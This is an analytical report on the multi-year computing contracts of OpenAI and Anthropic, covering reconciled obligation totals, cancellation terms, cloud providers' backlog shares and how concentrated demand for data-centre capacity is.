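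Nvidia also reduced its part in the Ohio project before the parties signed. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion but cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. The final guarantee is for up to $105 billion and covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts. It is a residual value guarantee, so Nvidia makes up the difference if the assets are worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia can choose to cover the rest of the campus later. If it doesn't, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). Few companies could guarantee that much, so the second half of the Ohio campus is less certain than the first.

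OpenAI's contract with Amazon, by contrast, grew. It began in November 2025 at $38 billion over seven years, and three months later the companies added $100 billion over eight years.

Oracle's building programme has had mixed results. In September 2026 Oracle said that events outside its control would prevent it from finishing Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, on time. It asked to postpone lease and loan payments on the site, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). Work is going better at two Texas sites, Abilene and Shackelford. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces a November statement in which Oracle said that Abilene was nearly complete and that it would start handing over Nvidia racks at Shackelford within weeks. Oracle also said it had all the money it needed to fulfil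 the OpenAI contract. Oracle was defending its own finances, but it would find it hard to invent the progress at Abilene, where OpenAI has already trained a model.

OpenAI may revise its data-centre plans for 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that the company was discussing its capacity expectations after candidates who favour restricting data centres won seats in the November elections.

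### What OpenAI has told investors

OpenAI has also given investors forecasts of its compute spending, which are plans rather than obligations. Newspapers have often compared these forecasts with the $1.4 trillion, and with one another, as if they all measured the same thing.

| Figure | When given | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Late 2025 | About eight years | About 30 gigawatts of infrastructure |
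| $600 billion | February 2026 | Through 2030 | Compute |
| $750 billion | Reported July 2026 | Through 2030 | Compute |
| $856 billion | July 2026, reported in September | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

The $600 billion figure that OpenAI gave investors covers spending only to 2030, while the earlier $1.4 trillion covers eight years from late 2025, which run to 2033. Many reporters took the new figure for a drastic cut, and Fortune (2026) set the two side by side. But OpenAI could have given both figures without changing its plan, because the later years of a growing plan are the most expensive. Suppose OpenAI spent *a* in 2026, 2*a* in 2027 and so on up to 8*a* in 2033. The eight years would come to 36*a* and the first five to 15*a*. If 36*a* is $1.4 trillion, then 15*a* is about $583 billion.

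OpenAI's capacity target also suggests that it had not cut its plans by half. In April 2026, two months after the supposed cut, it told investors it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $1.5 trillion to build. OpenAI could still spend much less than that by 2030, because cloud providers and landlords would pay most of the construction costs and recover them through charges that continue into the 2030s and 2040s. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion therefore probably reflects a change in what is being counted more than a smaller plan, though the end of the original Nvidia deal shows that the plan did partly change.

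The increase to $750 billion looks like a real change. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes both figures as spending on compute by 2030 and attributes the increase to competition for scarce computing. Parekh reports that the forecast rose to $750 billion from $665 billion, a figure from earlier in 2026. The increase is 25% from Hess's starting figure and about 13% from Parekh's.

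The $856 billion comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates that this is about 43% above February's figure, but warns that the two may cover different things, since the July figure includes infrastructure as well as compute. The warning is probably right, because OpenAI is unlikely to have added $106 billion to its plans within a few weeks of the $750 billion forecast. Most of the gap between those two figures probably comes from differences in what they include.

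OpenAI forecasts more spending through 2030 than its known contracts require. If it pays Oracle and Amazon in equal yearly amounts, about $240 billion of Oracle's contract and $90 billion of Amazon's will fall due by the end of 2030. Adding the full Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts, and $13 billion for SB Energy, brings the total to about $635 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because payments usually rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. At least $115 billion of the $750 billion forecast would then have to be for chip purchases, or for contracts that OpenAI has not yet signed or announced. OpenAI could drop any part it has not signed without penalty.

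### Can OpenAI cancel?

AIStockWire found no public document with cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's computing contracts, or 94% of the total. That sum equals the combined value of the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts. AIStockWire stresses that the lack of published terms does not mean OpenAI can cancel. OpenAI can cancel part of its remaining $42.4 billion in contracts, which are with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

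The public also doesn't know how much OpenAI must pay if it leaves capacity unused, whether it can postpone deliveries, or whether it can resell capacity it doesn't need. PitchBook writes that the commitments "do not flex downward", but nobody outside the companies can check that without the contracts.

Judging by its accounts, Oracle has probably concluded that OpenAI could not leave their contract without paying a substantial penalty, but it has not published what leaving would cost. Under the accounting rules for backlog, a seller may count only the period before the customer can first leave without such a penalty. Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter to August 2025, just after it signed the OpenAI contract, and had reached $664 billion a year later, according to Cape Fear Advisors. An increase of that size would be hard to explain if Oracle had counted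 only a small part of the contract.

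## What has Anthropic promised to buy?

Anthropic's obligations are easier to establish than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed the first public version on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations in the 10 November version, mostly for computing and supporting infrastructure.

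Most of these contracts are less than a year old. At the end of 2025, the date of its last audited accounts, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of June 2026, unaudited figures put the purchase commitments at about $265.6 billion and the leases at about $321.4 billion. Contracts signed or amended after June added about $245 billion more. Anthropic owns very little of this infrastructure, and its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million.

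Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, as it appears to, Anthropic must pay about $381 billion in the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030. That is an average of about $117 billion a year, compared with $70.7 billion in the first year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion.

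From 2031 the average falls to about $30 billion a year because many of the current contracts will have ended. Anthropic will probably have signed new ones by then, so this figure is a poor guide to what it will spend in the 2030s.

### Why the reported totals differ

Anthropic left a blank in its October prospectus where the total should have been, so reporters worked out totals of their own.

| Total | Reported in 2026 | What it covers |
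|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Late September | Computing, from a draft of the prospectus |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate of later purchases |
| Up to $750 billion | 21 and 26 October | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | 29 October | Contracts for Google's TPUs and for GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells |
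| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Purchase commitments and leases |

The September figure appears in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and the $800 billion in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) says that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because the company's commitments and leases came to about $105 billion at the time.

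The $475 billion that Kahn reports combines minimums with a maximum. It includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, which is exactly the sum of the October minimums for the three cloud providers ($110.0 billion for Amazon, $114.5 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft) and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But the SpaceX figure, about a quarter of the $475 billion, is the most that Anthropic might pay.

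The $750 billion is probably the sum of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of chip leases and $150 billion of extra Google computing between 2028 and 2031, which comes to $750.2 billion. The Google figure is the top of Anthropic's $125–150 billion estimate, which the company leaves out of its table of obligations.

The November totals are calculated differently. They include building leases but appear to leave out the Google estimate and most of the SpaceX maximum, so the rise from $750 billion to $900.9 billion within three weeks is not evidence that Anthropic signed $150 billion of new contracts. The two November totals cover the same kinds of obligation and differ by only $5.5 billion. If Anthropic buys the extra Google computing, its total will pass $1 trillion.

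### The main contracts

| Supplier | Term | Sum or capacity | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall; exit only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Exit after a breach by Microsoft, or from capacity it has not delivered |
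| SpaceX | May 2026 to 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Chip lessors | Five years | $125.2 billion before interest | – |
| Nscale | – | Up to $44.6 billion | Nscale must try to raise the money |
| Lambda | – | At least $34.9 billion | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda has no building |
| TeraWulf | 20 years | About 401 megawatts | Handover in 2027 and 2028 |
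| Volta Infra | Six years | $10 billion for 133 megawatts | – |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Sean calculates that they would cost Anthropic about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. The Google minimum had been $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

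The Google and Amazon contracts enforce their minimums with a true-up, a clause that makes Anthropic pay any shortfall. Anthropic describes the Amazon and Microsoft contracts as non-cancellable, but each has exceptions. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract if Amazon commits an uncured material breach, meaning a failure that is serious enough to undermine the contract's purpose and that Amazon does not fix within the time allowed. It cannot leave on the grounds that its customers have gone elsewhere, computing has become cheaper or a rival has a better chip.

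The Microsoft contract gives Anthropic more freedom to cancel. Microsoft will deliver the capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. This right could matter soon, because the contract began in November 2026, just after Microsoft told investors that outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Once Microsoft delivers a block, Anthropic must pay for it unless Microsoft breaches the contract.

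### SpaceX, on 90 days' notice

Anthropic and SpaceX have changed their agreement several times since May 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original terms, now out of date, of $1.25 billion a month and a 90-day exit. By late September, Anthropic's draft prospectus put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. In October, Anthropic gave the current maximum of $120.5 billion.

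Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026, and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the new exit terms for the two agreements. Either side can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March 2027, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Counting from December, Anthropic has firmly promised SpaceX between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the monthly fee divides between the agreements.

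The November totals probably include only a firm amount of this kind. On 2 November Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes about $45.8 billion of this to long-term contracts and leases, and $4.3 billion to contracts that are conditional or that one side can end. The remaining $19.7 billion is well below the roughly $35 billion that SpaceX would charge for a full year, but close to what Anthropic would owe it from October until the earliest exit dates.

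The short notice period protects Anthropic but also puts it at risk. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would have to replace a large amount of computing capacity within three months. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

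In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Most of it probably came from SpaceX, whose largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about the same amount of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first.

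### Five-year chips in twenty-year buildings

Much of that long-term capacity will come from what the company calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases the chips and pays partners to house and run them in buildings reserved for its use, instead of renting a finished service from a cloud provider. The first building opened in 2026. Forlini reports that the chip leases run for five years and will cost $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year.

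Anthropic can commit to the building first and to most of the chips later. It told investors that it arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, but buildings and power supplies take longer to arrange and require longer commitments. Some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, with take-or-pay terms and a price that rises every year. Some of the sites will generate electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost.

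Anthropic has therefore promised to pay for some of these sites for about four times as long as it has leased the chips. If it decides in 2032 that it needs less computing, it can let a chip lease end, but it will still owe up to 15 years of payments on the building and its power. It could try to find another tenant that needs a very large data centre in that location.

Anthropic has also made two promises about electricity whose cost is harder to estimate. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre owner's power contract, which it will owe only if the owner fails to pay. It has also promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. This second promise has no fixed amount.

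Anthropic's leases vary widely in size and length. The Kentucky lease, which Cape Fear Advisors found in TeraWulf's accounts, gives Anthropic roughly 401 megawatts for 20 years. In Norway, Anthropic will pay Volta Infra $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of hydroelectric capacity, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Forkast. That is about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI's rent in Ohio and Texas is far lower per gigawatt, largely because it covers no chips.

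The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts Anthropic's data-centre leasing deals at $530 billion. If that figure uses the same definitions as the prospectus, leases make up about three-fifths of the $900.9 billion. Parekh shows the capacity Anthropic expects from all its suppliers rising from 1.4 gigawatts to 5 during 2026, then to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

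### Contracts that may never start

Some of this capacity may never be delivered. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion of obligations, or 24%, came from contracts that one side could already end or that depended on conditions. These conditions include the supplier raising money, finding a building or obtaining regulatory approval. If all of these contracts fell through, Anthropic's obligations would be about $682 billion.

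Cape Fear Advisors name three suppliers whose contracts have such conditions. Nscale must use its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. Lambda, another specialist AI cloud, must secure the lease on its building, and $34.9 billion of its contract with Anthropic ends if it does not. Anthropic's purchases from the chipmaker AMD depend on terms including price, financing and capacity.

Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so these conditions barely affect the coming year's bill and matter more to the large increase that follows. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers could not borrow, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those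 companies for Anthropic's business.

Such failures could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on their cause. If lenders withdrew because demand for AI had weakened, Anthropic would escape some contracts for capacity it no longer needed. If they withdrew for other reasons while demand was still growing, Anthropic would lose capacity it was counting on and have to buy more at short notice, probably at a high price.

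### Ordering before demand is known

At the DealBook Summit, a business conference, in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company takes on such large obligations. According to EconoTimes, he argued that Anthropic has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue that computing will bring in. If it orders too little, it has to turn away customers, who go to competitors, but if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it.

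Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, and tries to order only as much as it could still pay for if that happened.

A standard formula for managing stock shows how cautious this rule is. If a shop loses *u* on each unit it runs short of and *o* on each unit it cannot sell, it makes the most profit on average by ordering up to the percentile *u*/(*u* + *o*) of its demand forecast. The 10th percentile is therefore right only if an unsold unit loses the shop nine times as much as a missing one. That might be reasonable for a company that could go bankrupt by ordering too much. But The Information reports that each server Anthropic switches on sooner could be "wildly profitable", and higher profits per server would increase what the company gives up by ordering so few.

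Some of Anthropic's later experience fits Amodei's account. The company told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past and that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the third quarter of 2026, it ran short and had to buy expensive computing at the last minute, as a company would if it planned for low growth and then grew quickly. Bad forecasting would have led to the same result, however.

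The rule may also be less cautious now than when Amodei described it. Anthropic's obligations were then about $105 billion, and they have since grown more than eightfold. Its forecasts may have risen just as fast, but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check where the 10th percentile lies. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. If it still follows the rule, its low-growth scenario must now include several more years of rapid growth. Even if its forecasts are sound, growth should fall below that scenario about one time in ten.

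## How much of the demand comes from these two developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under 40% of the future revenue that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet and CoreWeave have under contract, but a much smaller share of what these providers earn today. Outsiders can only estimate how much of the newly built capacity the two developers use.

A customer's share of a provider's revenue, backlog and new capacity can differ widely. For example, a provider might have two customers that each pay it $10 billion a year, one on a ten-year contract and the other on a contract renewed every year. The first customer would supply half of the provider's revenue but 91% of its backlog ($100 billion of $110 billion). If the provider opened only one new site that year and the first customer used all of it, that customer's share of new capacity would be 100%.

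### Shares of the backlog

The table shows each provider's backlog and how much of it each developer owes, in billions of dollars. A dash means no published figure.

| Provider | Backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 (September 2026) | 216–257 | 45 | 39–45% |
| Oracle | 664 (August 2026) | 300 | – | 45% |
| Amazon | 578 (September 2026) | 138 | 110 | 43% |
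| Alphabet | 520 (June 2026) | – | 121 | 23% |
| CoreWeave | 99 (March 2026) | 22 | – | 23% |
| Five together | about 2,540 | 676–717 | 276 | 38–39% |

Only Microsoft's row starts from a share that the provider stated. The other shares are inferred by dividing the value of the developers' published contracts by the provider's backlog. This probably overstates OpenAI's share, because a contract's face value includes computing that OpenAI has already used. The CoreWeave figure is a maximum, and Anthropic's figures are minimums.

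Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* reports a backlog of $392 billion in September 2025. OpenAI then agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing, and by December the backlog was $625 billion. TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter* puts OpenAI's share of the December backlog at 45%, or about $281 billion. In July 2026 Microsoft reported a backlog of $678 billion, with about a third of it, roughly $226 billion, attributed to OpenAI.

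These two shares are hard to reconcile because they imply that OpenAI's part of the backlog fell by $55 billion in six months, while Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the whole year to June was only $24.1 billion. Either the companies changed the contract or the two shares cover different things. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* puts the backlog at $677 billion at the end of September, almost unchanged. Subtracting OpenAI's latest quarter of spending from the July figure leaves about $216 billion, and subtracting its probable spending since December from the earlier figure leaves about $257 billion. OpenAI's share is therefore between 32% and 38%, and Anthropic's minimum adds almost 7 percentage points.

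Amazon's backlog, nearly all of it for AWS, rose from $496 billion in June to about $578 billion in September. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the September figure. OpenAI's $138 billion accounts for up to 24%. Both developers had signed their main Amazon contracts by April, so most of the $82 billion increase over the summer probably came from other customers.

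Alphabet's share is the least certain. Anthropic amended its Google contract several times up to October, so the minimum may have been lower in June, when Alphabet reported its backlog. But Anthropic also leases $125.2 billion of chips through other companies. If some of those companies buy TPU systems from Alphabet, part of Anthropic's demand will appear in the backlog under their names.

Outsiders have to infer most of these shares because of the disclosure rules. US companies must report any customer that supplies 10% or more of their annual revenue, but no similar threshold applies to backlog. Cape Fear Advisors point out that every numerical test for disclosing a customer or a deal covers a single year or a single transaction. A customer that will pay very little until 2027 can therefore account for almost half of a provider's backlog without the provider having to name it.

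The backlogs themselves also cover different things:

- Microsoft's includes all its business products, so a company's three-year contract for Office software counts alongside OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's executives told analysts in 2025 that it covered "numerous products" and customers of all sizes, as CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports.
- Oracle's includes software and support.
- Amazon's leaves out contracts that originally ran for a year or less, whereas Alphabet's now includes them.
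- CoreWeave's consists almost entirely of rented AI computing.

Microsoft's backlog includes software contracts unrelated to renting servers, so a third of the backlog equals more than a third of its cloud contracts.

### Why one count reaches 89%

AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed compute contracts as of November 2026. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, together 89% of the total. Microsoft is third with $70.9 billion and Meta fourth with $65.2 billion.

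The count uses face values and "up to" ceilings, and it covers only contracts large enough for a company to announce or describe in a filing. It therefore leaves out the thousands of ordinary businesses that rent from AWS or Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and anything that Meta or Alphabet builds for its own use. The 89% is a share of very large computing deals, and newspapers should not present it as a share of all demand for data centres.

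Some double counting is also possible. Microsoft rents servers from specialist AI clouds and rents computing to OpenAI, so the same servers could be counted in both Microsoft's $70.9 billion and OpenAI's $250 billion. AIStockWire lists another $201 billion of data-centre leases in a separate table because tenants often resell the space as cloud computing, which could also lead to double counting.

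Its largest entries broadly agree with the companies' filings:

- **Oracle, $300 billion, all from OpenAI.** The jump in Oracle's backlog after the companies signed leaves room for a contract of that size.
- **Microsoft, about $300 billion.** OpenAI's $250 billion and Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum come to $294.9 billion. Microsoft's backlog rose by $233 billion in the quarter when OpenAI signed, a little less than the contract because Microsoft was also delivering on older ones.
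- **Amazon, $248 billion.** This is exactly OpenAI's $138 billion plus the $110.0 billion minimum in Anthropic's prospectus.

Anthropic's cancellable contract with SpaceX is the least certain of the large entries. Judging by its method, AIStockWire counts the full $120.5 billion. Counting only the $12–19 billion that Anthropic has firmly promised would lower Anthropic's total to about $567 billion, but the two developers' combined share would still be 88% or 89%.

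Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

*H* = *s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *s*<sub>n</sub>²

OpenAI's share is 46.5%, Anthropic's 42.8%, Microsoft's 4.5% and Meta's 4.2%. The squares of these shares are 0.216, 0.183, 0.002 and 0.002, which add up to a concentration index of about 0.40. The remaining buyers are too small to change the result. The index would be 1 with a single buyer and 0.01 with a hundred equal buyers. Dividing 1 by the index shows that this market is as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal-sized buyers. American competition authorities, who normally apply the index to sellers, call a market highly concentrated above 0.18.

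Squaring gives large buyers extra weight, which suits a question about risk. Losing one of a hundred equal customers would barely affect suppliers as a group, but losing one when there are effectively only two and a half would hurt them badly. However, the index treats buyers as independent, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers. Total demand for computing might hardly change if one lost customers to the other, but both would need less at once if businesses lost interest in AI.

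### Shares of current revenue

Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of its total revenue, according to a quarterly filing reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). In the year to June, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion, or 7% of the total, so OpenAI's share is rising quickly.

OpenAI's share of the cloud business is higher. Azure's revenue for the quarter was $33.17 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), so OpenAI would supply 30% of it if all of the $10 billion were for Azure. But dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) explains that the $10 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which are not rent for servers. TechCrunch reports that the share is 20%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of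 September, so it earned at most about $12.5 billion in the quarter and would have owed Microsoft up to $2.5 billion of that. The rest of the $10 billion, $7.5 billion or more, would be at least 23% of Azure's revenue.

Some analysts have compared OpenAI's payments with Microsoft's AI revenue alone, and Corden (2026) reports one such estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the figures behind the comparison as $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June and annualised AI revenue of $37 billion in the March quarter. The first figure is 65% of the second, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is a full year's revenue and the second is a recent rate scaled up to a year.

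A fairer comparison uses Microsoft's AI revenue for the same year, which has to be estimated. Microsoft told investors in the spring that the $37 billion figure was up 123% from a year earlier. If growth was steady, the AI business took in roughly $31–34 billion over the year to June, and OpenAI accounted for 70–78% of it. The true share would be lower if Microsoft leaves OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments out of its AI figure.

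Anthropic accounts for a smaller share of current cloud revenue. Sean reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, up about 77% from the second. About $5.0 billion of that was for short-term computing, mostly from SpaceX, which leaves less than $5 billion for Amazon, Google and everyone else. AWS took in $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and has grown since, so Anthropic's payments can hardly have exceeded 15% of AWS's revenue, even if Amazon received all of the remainder. But Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers, and that revenue depends on Anthropic's models.

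Oracle has the largest backlog relative to its current revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the backlog is 9.9 times annual revenue, which implies revenue of about $67 billion. Microsoft's backlog is about twice its annual revenue. If OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, as PitchBook reports, it will pay almost as much as all of Oracle's customers combined do now.

A provider can depend on a developer indirectly. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and probably used much of the computing capacity it rented to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave's accounts would record that revenue as Microsoft's, and so understate OpenAI's share of the demand.

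### Shares of new capacity

The best available evidence on capacity is in gigawatts, and most of it concerns data centres that suppliers have yet to build. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up Anthropic's announced deals. 龙玥's Chinese account of that analysis, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, reports that Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and early September 2026, in addition to the one or two gigawatts it already had. Amazon and Google are to supply 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts. OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

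Parekh shows Anthropic's capacity growing by 3.6 gigawatts in 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 2026 capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would pay for about 15 gigawatts, so Anthropic's increase would be roughly a quarter of that. Including Oracle and the Chinese companies in TrendForce's forecast raises the total to about 19 gigawatts and lowers Anthropic's share to about a fifth. If OpenAI added as much as Anthropic, the two would take roughly two-fifths to a half of the year's new capacity.

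That estimate could easily be wrong by a third in either direction. Some of the capex pays for warehouses and for sites that will open in later years, which makes the estimate of new capacity too high. But the estimate also leaves out SpaceX, which supplies much of Anthropic's new computing.

Shares measured in dollars may also understate how much capacity Amazon and Google are preparing for Anthropic. The 11 gigawatts are expected to cost Anthropic a little over $300 billion over about a decade. In Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of rental prices, five-year contracts for AI computing cost $9.7–18.7 billion per gigawatt each year. At those prices, $300 billion would pay for all 11 gigawatts for less than three years. Amazon and Google may charge much less because they use their own chips, or much of the capacity may arrive late in the decade. Otherwise Anthropic will have to pay far more than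 it has promised if it wants to use all 11 gigawatts.

### Who else needs the capacity?

Some of the spending has little to do with either developer. Meta spent $34.9 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, mostly for its own services, and Amazon spent $27.6 billion outside AWS. Together these were about 30% of the four largest companies' total. AWS, Microsoft and Alphabet spent the remaining 70%, and they divide their computing between cloud customers and their own products.

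Meta's demand does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic being able to pay, but it has its own risks. Fitzgerald quotes Meta's executives describing Muse, the company's AI model, as "very compute-intensive to run". They expect to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to profit from it once it has enough revenue. If Muse becomes that efficient, each task will need a fraction of the computing, so Meta will fill its new data centres only if people use Muse far more.

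Microsoft has more evidence of demand for its own products. *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office software, had over 30 million paid seats by July 2026. Even at the full list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in about $10.8 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the $40 billion a year that OpenAI now pays. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in the following quarter the number of Copilot customers paying by usage rose by more than 75%, and use of paid AI credits on GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, more than doubled. Nadella gave these growth rates without the sums involved.

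Microsoft has also tried to limit its dependence on OpenAI. In October 2025, according to CRN Asia, Nadella told analysts that the company had turned down some business because it did not want all its demand to be of one kind and needed computing power for its own research. OpenAI's payments have since grown faster than the rest of Azure, so this policy has probably slowed the concentration of demand without reversing it.

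The evidence is less direct for Alphabet. It runs Search, YouTube and its Gemini models on its own infrastructure, and it rents capacity from SpaceX because it doesn't have enough. That suggests Alphabet could use more computing than it has. But it must also supply Anthropic, and that contract might be the reason for the shortage.

#### Are other cloud customers growing?

Azure's revenue from customers other than OpenAI is growing, though more slowly than its total revenue, which rose 48% in a year, from about $22.4 billion a quarter to $33.2 billion. Microsoft billed OpenAI $17 billion for 2025, or $4.25 billion a quarter if spread evenly. If all of OpenAI's payments went to Azure in both years, OpenAI supplied just over half of the increase, and revenue from everyone else grew by about 28%. Leaving out the revenue-sharing payments could raise or lower that figure a little, but it is still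 fast growth for a business of this size.

Amazon's contracts are stronger evidence of large and growing demand from customers other than the two developers. AWS had a backlog of $200 billion in September 2025, before OpenAI signed. Subtracting both developers' contracts from the latest backlog leaves at least $330 billion. Other customers' commitments therefore grew by at least 65% in a year, even if none of the original $200 billion came from Anthropic. Some of these customers, however, may be other AI companies with similar risks.

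Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's executives expect AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. They also say that customers who spend more on AI buy more ordinary storage and computing. The forecast is weaker evidence than the backlog because it includes payments from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are due to rise steeply in those years.

#### Could unmet demand fill the gap?

Cloud providers have been short of capacity for more than a year. In October 2025 Microsoft expected its shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Foley 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*), and a year later it was still waiting for late deliveries. Prices suggest the shortage is real. Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months. Three-year contracts at IREN, another specialist AI cloud, bring in just over $20 million, and five-year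 contracts bring in $9.7–18.7 million.

A provider that lost a customer in late 2026 could probably rent out the servers again quickly, perhaps at a higher price. Current prices give less reason for confidence about later years. Providers are selling five years of computing at a quarter to a half of the short-term rate, which they would have little reason to do if they expected the shortage to last. They accept the discount partly because lenders want long contracts, and probably also because they expect prices to fall.

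Some of the unmet demand also comes from the two developers. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter makes it one of the largest buyers in the short-term market. If its growth stopped, it would need less of its contracted capacity and stop bidding for more, so short-term prices would fall just as suppliers were looking for new tenants.

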